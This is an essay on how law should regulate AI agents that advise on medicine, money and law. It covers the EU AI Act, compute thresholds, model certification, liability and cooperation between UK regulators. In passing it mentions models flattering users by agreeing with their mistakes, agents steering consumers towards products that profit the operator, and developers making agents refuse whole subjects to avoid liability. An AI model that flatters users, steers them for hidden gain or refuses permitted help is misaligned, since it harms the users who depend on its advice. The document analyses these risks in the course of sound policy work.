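The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 EU law, delayed the high-risk rules but not the main duties for general-purpose models. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and came into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
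| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products, such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

The Slovenian communications regulator, AKOS, notes that the delay does not apply to the transparency duty for systems that interact directly with people. A worker in Dublin should therefore already be able to learn that they are talking to an AI system. If a version of the agent were a medical device, the high-risk rules for it would not start until August 2028.

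### The case for a compute trigger

A threshold based on training compute makes clear whether a model is covered before anyone has used it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call compute the most suitable measure available for finding general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny, because it is measurable and correlates with ability and risk. They regard it as a first filter, after which regulators should look at the model itself.

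The correlation was strong while developers improved models mainly by enlarging pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers had found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the size of a training run and the model's performance. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could therefore use a new model's inputs to estimate roughly how capable it would be. They could also see which companies were buying enough chips and electricity to build one.

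A high compute threshold also spares small companies. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that thresholds are the best tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation. Without one, a law might have to cover every developer or make officials test every model to find the few that matter.

### SB 1047 and the case against

California nearly adopted a compute trigger with SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He asked whether the state should instead "evaluate the system's actual risks" regardless of cost and computation, and warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

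OpenAI's release of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, soon supported part of the objection. o1 performs better on many tasks when it has more time to think, so some of its ability comes from the compute it uses for each answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered it.

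Training compute is hard to count. States would have to decide whether to include the compute that another model used to write the training data, whether to count a failed run that the developer restarts from a saved copy, and whether all the later work of a model that keeps learning after release counts as training. They could decide differently, so one model might fall under the rules in California but not in New York. Developers would also have a reason to choose the method that kept them just below the threshold.

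Compute thresholds can also cover too many companies. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary companies may cross a threshold that only the leading developers could once reach. SB 1047 included a minimum training cost to try to prevent this. Raising the threshold regularly would solve that problem but make it easier to miss small, capable models.

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive feedback. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models may have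 used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Anthropic's statement that it trained most of this year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. This is strong evidence that a threshold of 10^26, which California's SB 53 still uses, can miss leading models. The report quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25. McCandlish expects that change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

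A lower compute threshold would help for a while. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today could be matched by one that takes about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three. A threshold of 10^25 would then cover the first replacement but not the second, although all three models could do the same things.

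Regulators could instead measure the model directly. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, values the measure for research but notes that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and to be honest and helpful. Two models with the same loss could therefore give the worker very different advice.

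These objections weaken the case for using compute as a sign of dangerous ability. Compute was never a promising guide to the quality of advice. A huge model can overlook the hospital bill, and a small one connected to a good drug database can answer the question about the rash correctly, so a regulator that cares about the quality of advice has to examine the advice itself.

### Examining a model for each occupation

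Regulators could require AI models to pass exams, as doctors, lawyers and investment advisers do before they practise. They could issue separate certificates for fields such as medicine and law, and some models could hold several. This would apply the logic of activity-based regulation to the model, and would give a general agent a way to qualify for work in fields where Illinois now licenses only people.

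Most detailed proposals concern medicine. In *The Regulation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2024), David Blumenthal and Bakul Patel suggest regulating generative AI used in patient care more like a clinician than a device. As with doctors, this would involve training, exams, supervision, later checks on competence and discipline for failures. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), Bressman, Shachar and colleagues ask whether it is time to license AI, because device rules suit software with one narrow function better than software that does much of a clinician's work. In Congress, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* would let AI prescribe drugs if the FDA authorised the technology and the state allowed it.

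Parts of this already exist. Utah's pilot with Doctronic resembles a period of supervised practice, and the FDA has suggested exams for medical agents. Neither is a general medical licence, because Utah approved one company's service for one task and the FDA's suggestion is not a rule.

An exam measures a person's competence indirectly. A human who passes the bar exam can almost certainly also read a calendar, remember what a client said ten minutes ago and notice when a question makes no sense. Examiners don't test those abilities because people who lack them rarely reach the exam. A model may answer the legal questions perfectly and still forget the client's age.

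*Regulating AI Agents* gives an example of this unevenness. Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its offices. Claude found suppliers and managed stock but sold some goods below cost. An improved version did much better there, but when it ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Anyone who had certified the system after the second office trial would have been wrong about how it behaved elsewhere.

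Regulators could certify models without banning uncertified ones, just as the law in some occupations restricts who can use a title but not who can do the work. An agent could show the worker that its current version had passed a medical test. Allowing uncertified agents would keep help available to people who can't afford professionals, but certification would protect them only if they noticed the certificate and understood what the test had covered.

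### What professional tests measure

Leading AI models already score highly on exams for chartered financial analysts. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, gave models mock versions of the three exams. The best model scored 97.6% at the first level, and another scored 94.3% at the second. The exams test knowledge and analysis, often with multiple-choice questions.

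Percentile ranks can mislead. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. Eric Martínez later compared GPT-4 only with people who had passed, and estimated that it stood at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays. The essay result was more relevant to lawyers' work, which involves more writing than answering multiple-choice questions.

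Newer tests are closer to professional work. Harvey, a legal AI company, built BigLaw Bench from tasks that lawyers bill for, and reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had scored 90.2%. In the Finance Agent test, built by the evaluation company Vals AI, models research companies using public filings and search tools. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 scored 60.7% on this test. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6.

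OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 health conversations, with marking criteria written by 262 doctors. A model can lose marks for failing to ask about something important, which a multiple-choice exam can't test. OpenAI's o3 model scored 60% when the test came out.

| Test | What the model has to do | What is missing for the Chicago worker |
|---|---|---|
| BigLaw Bench | Produce work for lawyers | A user who can't spot a legal mistake |
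| Finance Agent | Analyse companies | Household savings, and a bill that is about to arrive |
| HealthBench | Write the next reply in a medical conversation | Money, law and actions taken after the reply |

The tests also leave out much of the product. A benchmark usually starts each case from scratch, but a general agent may remember last month's conversations. An agent that passes with one set of search tools may do worse when the operator replaces them or connects it to a brokerage account. Developers can also update a model every few weeks, while a doctor's abilities change more slowly. If an exam took three months and the developer released a new version every two, each version would be replaced before its exam ended.

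Mixed sessions are the hardest to cover. Suppose examiners write 20 medical situations, 20 financial ones and 20 legal ones. Testing each field separately takes 60 cases, but there are 8,000 ways to combine one situation from each. Examiners could test only a sample, ideally combinations in which a fact from one field should change an answer in another, as when a planned operation affects a proposal to buy shares. A model certified separately in all three fields might not have faced any of these combinations.

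### MAI-DxO

The cases examiners choose can affect how an AI system compares with doctors. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes research published in *Science* in October, in which the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, and doctors with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

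MAI-DxO is a layer of software around a language model. It has the model play a panel of doctors with different jobs, such as keeping a list of possible diagnoses, choosing tests, arguing against the leading theory and watching the cost. An earlier paper on the system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), compared models with and without this layer. OpenAI's o3 alone diagnosed about 79% of 304 hard cases correctly but ordered tests worth about $7,850 per case. With MAI-DxO, it got 80% right for about $2,400 per case, and a more expensive setting reached 85.5%. MAI-DxO also improved the results of models from other companies.

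With o3, most of the diagnostic skill came from the model, and most of the restraint in ordering tests came from the software around it. Testing o3 alone would have shown that it diagnoses well but given no useful information about how the finished system spends a patient's money. The Chicago worker, whose insurance is about to end, would care about both the diagnosis and the cost.

The study's conditions were easier than the worker's session, because the simulated patient answered questions accurately and supplied test results on request, while real users leave things out. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios. Three language models working alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better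 than people using their usual sources. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but the tested models' exam scores would have predicted more success than users had.

An occupational certificate should therefore cover the product people use, which is a particular version of the model with its instructions, memory and tools. The examination should include trials with ordinary users, and the operator should hold the certificate. A test of the model alone could still be a useful first stage. The confidential developer filings the FDA has suggested would fit this arrangement, because each operator could then concentrate on what it had added.

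### What only the developer can fix

Some faults are much easier to fix in the model. *Regulating AI Agents* gives as examples a model that repeats private information from its training data or produces prohibited content. Each operator could build its own filter, but some would do it badly, while a change to the model reaches every operator. The same is true of sycophancy, which Anthropic reduced across several subjects between two versions of Claude.

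Shared testing also costs less. Suppose 500 operators build on one model and each would spend $50,000, or $25 million in total, to check whether it changes its medical answers to please the user. The developer could run a far more thorough test for $2 million, publish the result and leave operators to check how their own instructions and tools affect the model's answers.

Neither the EU's model rules nor California's SB 53 makes developers run this test. Legislators could require them to test, before each major release, for a short list of faults that affect advice in every field, such as agreeing with users' mistakes, ignoring facts given earlier and sounding certain without good reason. Developers would give the results to operators and regulators. They would not have to predict every use of the model, so this requirement would avoid the objection Coglianese and Crum raise against detailed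 rules for general-purpose AI.

Testing before release would also help people who use open-weight models at home, though less reliably. Once someone has downloaded a model, the developer can't make them install a better version, and users can retrain it to remove its caution. The worker would benefit from any faults the developer fixed before release, but a fault discovered later would remain until the worker replaced the model.

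## Who is responsible for each act of the agent?

A developer can remove some faults before release, but the Chicago worker may still act on a wrong answer. The law must then settle who should have prevented the mistake, whom a regulator can punish and who compensates the worker. These may be different parties. A regulator could fine an operator for acting without a licence while the worker still bears the whole loss.

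### The four acts

The session could be set up in two ways. In the first, the agent works under licensed firms. A clinic's doctor takes responsibility for the answer about the medicine, an investment adviser for the portfolio, a broker for the trades and a law firm for the letter. In the second, the operator offers the agent directly to the worker, and the only licensed firm involved is the broker that executes the orders.

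The two activity-based columns in the table follow present American law. The other two assume that legislators adopt the company-wide duties and pre-release tests discussed earlier, because existing laws on frontier developers cover only catastrophes. Those two columns are the same in both versions, since neither approach depends on a licence. Each cell names the party that must prevent the harm, and that party is also the one punished unless the cell gives a different answer.

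| The agent's act | Activity-based, with licensed firms | Activity-based, agent offered directly | Entity-based | Model-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blames the medicine for the rash | Doctor | Operator, if software can practise medicine or the agent is a device; otherwise nobody | Operator, for letting an unchecked diagnosis shape the investment advice | Developer, for not testing whether the model endorses users' theories |
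| Recommends a portfolio | Investment adviser | Operator, if its answers count as investment advice; otherwise nobody | Operator, for ignoring the $18,000 bill | Developer, for not testing whether the model forgets earlier facts |
| Places the trades | Broker | Broker, for faulty orders; nobody is punished for a bad choice of fund, and the user bears the loss | Operator, for letting the agent exceed the user's limits | Developer, for not testing whether the model ignores such limits |
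| Drafts the reply to the employer | Lawyer | Operator, if drafting counts as practising law; otherwise nobody, and the user bears the result | Operator, for putting the worker's medical details in the letter | Developer, for not testing whether the model invents legal citations |

Activity-based regulation gives simple answers when licensed firms are involved. A doctor who adopts the agent's diagnosis is responsible for it, just as if a junior colleague had suggested it. When no licensed firm is involved, most of the answers depend on a condition, and the worker may have to wait years for a court to decide whether it is met.

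Winning that argument might not help the worker much either. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that clients can use the Investment Advisers Act to cancel an unlawful contract and recover what they paid the adviser, but not to claim damages. A year's subscription at $20 a month costs $240, but the worker lost $5,400 when the market fell before the bill arrived. State law may allow the worker to recover more.

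American brokers with direct access to an exchange must run automatic checks on orders, but these won't catch every mistake an agent makes. A check could stop an order for $600,000 of shares from an account that holds $60,000, but not an unwise order for $60,000. Banks, meanwhile, are limiting the losses they will cover. JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). That may be fair to a customer who ignored the bank's security advice, but it is harder to justify when the customer's only mistake was to trust a recommendation they couldn't judge.

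### Knowledge and control

A party can fairly be held responsible for a harm only if it knew enough to foresee the harm and was able to stop it. Reed and colleagues take this principle from the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that one party must have the knowledge and the ability at the same time. Most regulation assumes that the licensed firm has both, because its own staff do the work.

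In an AI supply chain, the knowledge needed to predict an agent's error can be divided among several companies. Suppose an investment adviser buys an agent. The model's developer knows that the model sometimes loses figures in long conversations. The company that adapts it for advisers adds a memory tool that saves only a summary of each session. The adviser sees only the final recommendation. If the summary omits an $18,000 bill, none of the three companies could have predicted that from what it knew.

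Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a licensed firm may not know about such a risk. Its suppliers may keep it confidential, they may not have noticed it, or it may arise only when their products work together. The law can also discourage firms from finding out, because a firm that monitors its agent closely collects evidence of its own breaches, while one that hardly looks can plead ignorance.

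An agent's autonomy doesn't necessarily excuse the organisation that uses it. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. It argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the data protection authority rejected this, because an organisation that chooses to use such a system is responsible for what it does with the results. Regulators tend to soften such strict duties by publishing guidance and going easier on firms that follow it.

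Reed and colleagues write mostly about regulated organisations that use other companies' AI, as in the first version of the session. The problem is almost the reverse when a developer offers its own agent directly. OpenAI, for example, trains the model behind ChatGPT, chooses its tools and runs the service, so it has more knowledge and control than an outside adviser would, but fewer settled duties towards the worker.

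### Four remedies

Reed and colleagues propose several ways to bring knowledge and responsibility back together. Microsoft, a large AI supplier, provided funding for the research, although some of the proposals would put new burdens on companies like it.

The first remedy is to work through contracts. The FCA already requires firms that outsource important work to ensure their suppliers disclose problems, cooperate with the regulator and give access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial firms. Developers may resist similar terms for agents because they can't predict what an agent will do. This remedy also needs a regulated firm to write the contract, so it doesn't help the Chicago worker, who can't negotiate with OpenAI.

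Regulators could also supervise the suppliers themselves. But foreign governments may object, and a developer that sells worldwide could face conflicting demands from many countries.

A third proposal would require an AI system to do at least as well as a human in the same situation, much as Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* expects self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A court could then ask an employment lawyer whether a competent colleague would have noticed the 21-day rule on the worker's severance offer. But when no law firm is involved, the court must first decide whether to compare the agent with a lawyer or a well-informed friend. Reed and colleagues accept that society might tolerate a medical system slightly worse than a specialist if it gave people much faster access. The worker, who is about to lose health insurance, might likewise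 accept slightly worse legal advice to get it much sooner.

Finally, they want reviewers to oversee the agent while it is running, with access to its logs and test results and possibly the power to suspend it. Reviewers would need AI to oversee so many sessions, and Mills has recommended that the FCA build an AI supervisory system.

### Named managers and critical suppliers

British financial law makes individuals as well as firms responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a financial firm must name the senior managers responsible for each part of its business. If the firm breaks the rules in one of those parts, the regulator can punish the manager responsible for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

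Regulators have applied the regime to a failure that involved a technology supplier. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system run by a company in the same group, and many customers couldn't use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that the bank supervised the supplier properly.

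A manager at an advisory firm could face a similar penalty for accepting a developer's assurances about an agent without testing it. Reasonable steps might include test sessions in which customers mention a hospital bill and then ask about shares. The threat of a penalty is weaker when the agent does something nobody could have foreseen. Mills judged that the regime works well only up to the level of autonomy at which a person still decides on the AI's recommendations. The penalty doesn't apply to executives of an AI company that the FCA doesn't regulate.

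Developers have a partial equivalent in the EU. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires them to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. But the developer is the one fined for breaking the AI Act's model rules, and the responsibilities concern systemic risks, so no manager has to answer for an agent's poor advice on severance.

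The UK also supervises some of the companies that financial firms depend on. Since 2025 the Treasury has been able to designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated supplier must assess itself every year, rehearse its response to incidents and undergo an annual review. In July 2026 Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to be designated by the end of the year.

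This would help if a model that thousands of advisers use suddenly stopped working. But the duties mainly concern operational risk and resilience, so a supplier could meet them even if its model gave poor advice. Designation also depends on how much the financial system relies on the supplier, not on how many people ask its chatbot about their savings.

### A business is responsible for its agent

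Consumer law covers more companies because it applies to businesses whether or not they need a licence. In March the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces British consumer law, issued guidance for businesses that use agents to deal with customers. According to the guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for its agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may also have to compensate customers.

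The CMA expects businesses to train and test their agents, monitor them with regular human checks, and fix problems quickly. In one of its examples, a deal comparison service's agent asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest match. The service must disclose how much of the market it has searched and any links with suppliers. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* notes that the guidance isn't legally binding but shows what the CMA will look for when enforcing the law.

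If the worker were in London, UK consumer law would be one of the few sets of rules that clearly applied to an unlicensed operator. The CMA's research paper, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), identifies a risk that agents will steer people towards products that are more profitable for a business but less suitable for them. According to the paper, such steering is likely to be unlawful if it harms consumers' economic interests. An operator that took a hidden fee for recommending a fund could therefore be breaking the law, whether or not the recommendation counted as regulated advice.

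Consumer law is weaker against an honest mistake. The operator might recommend putting all $60,000 into a good, cheap fund, disclose everything relevant about the fund and still overlook the hospital bill. A licensed adviser would have had to check whether the investment suited the customer. The CMA would have to argue that the operator had misled the customer or failed to take reasonable care, which is a less specific standard than suitability.

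### Provider, deployer and modifier

The EU AI Act assigns duties by each company's role. The model's developer and the provider of a high-risk system, which is often the operator, have the duties already described. The deployer, such as a licensed firm that uses the system in its work, must monitor it, assign trained people to oversee it and suspend it if it becomes dangerous.

A company can also change roles. If a recruitment agency turned a general agent into a tool for ranking job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. Under an amendment passed in 2026, the original provider would then have to supply technical documents, explain the system's known limitations and allow access for testing. These duties directly address the separation of knowledge and control. However, the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt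 its system for high-risk use, so one sentence in its documentation could leave the company that most needs the information without it.

*Regulating AI Agents* criticises the arrangement for several reasons. Providers must design or specify measures for human oversight, but deployers, who are closest to what the system does, have no clear duty to implement all of them. Companies that make tools for agents are neither model providers nor system providers, so the supplier of a drug database that the agent consulted about the rash would owe little beyond its contractual duties. People harmed by a breach cannot sue under the Act itself, though they may be able to sue under other EU laws.

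The direct version creates a further gap because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal purposes. A worker in Dublin who used the agent at home would not be a deployer, and no licensed firm would be there to act as one. Nobody would have to assign a trained person to oversee the session unless the authorities treated the operator as the deployer of its own agent. Even then, the duty would apply only if the agent were high-risk, and most of the worker's requests fall outside the Act's list of high-risk uses.

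### Suing for negligence or breach of contract

Private law can compensate people harmed by an agent, whereas regulators mostly punish. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of English lawyers and judges, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement on harms that AI causes unintentionally. The statement isn't binding, but courts have few AI cases to follow, and judges and lawyers have often cited the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, as Tom Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*.

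The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) concluded that English law can deal with most AI harms without a new regime. An AI system isn't a legal person, so responsibility falls on the people and companies that build, supply and use it. Contracts will usually settle who pays within the supply chain, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). Where no contract applies, the injured person has to prove negligence, meaning that someone owed them a duty of care and caused the harm by breaching it. Careless users and developers of narrow applications are most likely to be liable. The developer of a general-purpose model usually won't be liable for uses it couldn't foresee.

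The taskforce thinks a developer, a deployer or both would very probably be liable for harm that an AI system causes by acting on its own, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. For deliberate misuse, it compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, which isn't normally liable for a stabbing. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* adds that the more general the AI, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be before its developer was liable for someone else's misuse.

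That distinction matters to the worker, who did not misuse the agent. OpenAI publishes figures showing that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about health and money, so it could hardly argue that the worker's questions were unforeseeable. An operator might still argue that it couldn't have foreseen a particular error, such as leaving a bill out of a summary.

The CMA's comparison with an employee doesn't fully apply in private law. An employer must pay for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer was careful. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that nobody can be liable for an AI system in this way, because the law can only transfer liability from one person to another. The worker would have to show that a company or one of its staff was careless, perhaps by releasing the agent without testing it on sessions like this one. If everyone took reasonable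 care, the worker bears the loss.

A claim is easier to bring when a licensed professional is involved. Hospitals, for example, owe patients a duty that they can't hand over to a supplier, so the patient has one obvious defendant. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) relays the taskforce's example of an NHS trust that uses a faulty diagnostic tool. The trust can't avoid a patient's claim by blaming the tool's developer, though it may be able to recover part of the cost from the developer afterwards, according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026).

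A company can also be liable for what its chatbot tells customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about discounted bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. That chatbot described Air Canada's own fares, whereas a general agent usually describes medicines, funds or job offers that come from someone other than its operator.

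Damages for purely financial loss are harder to recover than damages for an injury because courts in England and most American states restrict negligence claims for such loss. Illinois makes an exception for businesses that supply information to guide others in business transactions. An agent's operator could fit that description, but a court might not regard a worker's investment of retirement savings as a business transaction.

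The worker's own conduct can reduce the payment. The taskforce mentions users who ignore an AI system's warnings or fail to step in when errors appear. If an English court put a third of the blame on the worker for approving the trades, the $5,400 would fall to $3,600. In Illinois, someone more than 50% to blame for their own injury recovers nothing for negligence. Consent screens could therefore protect the operator more than the user, because the worker who clicks "approve" may not know what to check.

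Contracts can leave the worker with even less. If the operator's terms limit its liability to a year's subscription fees and require private arbitration, the worker could claim at most $240, and few people would hire a lawyer for that. English consumer law restricts such clauses more than American law generally does.

### The EU's new product liability rules

Product liability law makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, and the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. The taskforce thinks this law will rarely apply in the UK to an AI system that isn't part of a physical product, but the Law Commission is reviewing it.

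The EU has gone further, with a new directive that brings AI and other software within its product liability rules, according to Inside Privacy. The new rules apply to products put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected from the 9th, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Products already on sale by then stay under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies them, as Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains. A developer that keeps replacing the model behind its agent may therefore soon come under the new rules.

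A company that develops an agent or sells it under its own brand counts as a manufacturer, and its terms of service can't exclude liability to the victim, ActuIA reports. Courts can presume that the agent was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes either too difficult to prove. Victims must always be able to claim against a company in the EU, even if the manufacturer is elsewhere, according to EUbusiness.

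The directive covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not lost investments or a poor severance deal. It could therefore help with only one of the worker's four requests, the one about the medicine, and only if the worker suffered physical or psychological harm.

Even that claim faces an obstacle. An Austrian newspaper's health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader was injured. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product. The new directive's preamble repeats that information is not a product, and an operator could argue that the agent's answer about the rash is information too. The worker could reply that the fault lay in the software, which should have asked about other medicines before it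 answered. A federal judge in Florida made a similar distinction in 2025, when she allowed product liability claims against Character.AI over the app's design but not over the ideas its characters expressed.

The start date also won't have the same effect in every country. EU countries have until 9 December to pass national laws that implement the directive. Reed Smith found that by late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and Ireland hadn't published a draft. If Ireland is late, a worker in Dublin generally couldn't rely on the directive itself against a private company. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) still allows claims for breach of contract or negligence under national law.

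A second EU proposal, which the Commission withdrew in 2025, would have made negligence claims easier to prove in AI cases, including those about lost money. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, an October podcast, Ramsha Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain. Lawmakers are divided over whether to bring back AI liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

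### Would developers refuse to help?

One way to close these gaps is to make the developer pay for every harm its model causes, whoever was using it. The objection is that developers would then block whole subjects, because they would pay for all the harm but receive only a small part of the benefit.

Suppose an answer about a medicine saves the average user $15 in time and clinic fees, and one answer in 20,000 causes $100,000 of harm. The average harm is $5, so an answer leaves users $10 better off on average. If the company earns two cents from an answer and has to pay for all the harm, it loses an average of $4.98 per answer. It would do better to refuse, and users would lose an average of $10 for every refused question. The company could charge more, but people with little money, who often have nowhere else to ask, would be the first to stop asking.

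Something like this has happened with vaccines. In the US, lawsuits over the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose from nine in 1978–81 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, and two of the three American manufacturers left the market. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring proof of fault.

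The vaccine case supports the objection to unlimited liability, but few existing rules impose it. Under negligence law, a developer that tests its model properly and fixes known faults doesn't pay for the errors that remain, so it has less reason to refuse. But a user harmed by a careful developer gets nothing. A fund could compensate such users for medical injuries. In the example, a user who asked four such questions a year would need to contribute about $20. A fund would be harder to run for investments or letters, because people lose money on sensible investments too, and someone would have to decide which losses were the agent's fault.

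Liability for each kind of error could also fall on the party best able to prevent it. The developer would pay if it hid or failed to test for a fault in the model, the operator if it chose unsafe tools or settings, and the licensed firm if it relied on the agent without checking. None of them would then have a reason to refuse every medical question, although an operator might still refuse the riskiest.

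Companies can also prohibit a use in their terms, as OpenAI did with tailored legal advice, which is easier than making the agent refuse. If such a clause removed their liability, the worker would still get the advice but carry all the risk. Courts and regulators can prevent this by judging companies on what their agents do for users, and by treating a use as foreseeable when the company's own figures show it is common.

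## How can several regulators oversee one agent?

Officials can judge a company by what its agent does only if they find out what it did. Suppose the agent in the Chicago session makes the mistake that no single regulator has to look for. It is wrong about the medicine and therefore recommends putting all $60,000 into shares. The market then falls, and the hospital bill arrives after all. The worker would probably complain about the money first, because the brokerage statement shows the loss but not the medical error that caused it.

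The table follows that complaint through five ways of organising supervision.

| Arrangement | What officials would see | Who would act first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing regulators coordinate | Each sees the part its own law covers | Whoever receives the complaint, probably a securities regulator | Nobody can order another regulator to act |
| Umbrella supervisor | Reports on each part, and the operator's controls | The regulator of the part that failed | It may know only what the other regulators report |
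| General AI regulator | The whole session, if it can demand records | The AI regulator | It can't judge the medical answer without help |
| Self-regulatory body | The developer's tests and controls | The body's own examiners | Current proposals cover catastrophes, not advice |
| Registration and shared records | The same record, open to every regulator | Whoever notices a pattern | A record doesn't oblige anyone to act |

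### Coordination between existing regulators

The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) links the FCA, the CMA, the communications regulator Ofcom, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. In the DRCF's discussion paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026), all four agree that existing law applies to agents.

The paper uses the example of a retailer whose agent recommends products, changes orders and gives refunds. The ICO might ask whether the agent decides by itself who gets credit. The FCA would take an interest if the agent recommended store credit or insurance, and the CMA would if it steered customers away from rivals' offers. Less obviously, Ofcom might have a role, because an agent that checks prices on several websites might count as a search engine under the *Online Safety Act 2023*. Its provider would then have to assess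 the risk of showing users illegal content, such as fraud. An agent that compared funds on several websites for a worker in London might come under the same rules.

The four regulators would oversee only part of that worker's session. The FCA could examine the portfolio and the trades, the CMA could examine any misleading claims, and the ICO could examine how the worker's health details reached a conversation about money. No medical or legal regulator belongs to the forum. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency would oversee the false diagnosis that caused the loss if the agent counted as a medical device, and no regulator would oversee the severance letter.

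The forum can't fill these gaps itself. DRCF (2026) describes it as a voluntary body. Because it isn't a legal entity, DRCF's *Call for Views* (2025) warned companies that anything they submitted would count as submitted to all four regulators. That spares a company from explaining its agent four times. But the forum can't license, fine or give orders to anyone, and if the ICO wanted an agent to delete the hospital bill while the FCA wanted it to keep the bill, the two regulators would have to settle the matter themselves. The members also don't yet share a vocabulary. The law firm Ashurst notes that the March paper puts "collaborator" fourth on a five-level scale of agent autonomy. In the Mills review for the FCA, collaboration is the second of five levels.

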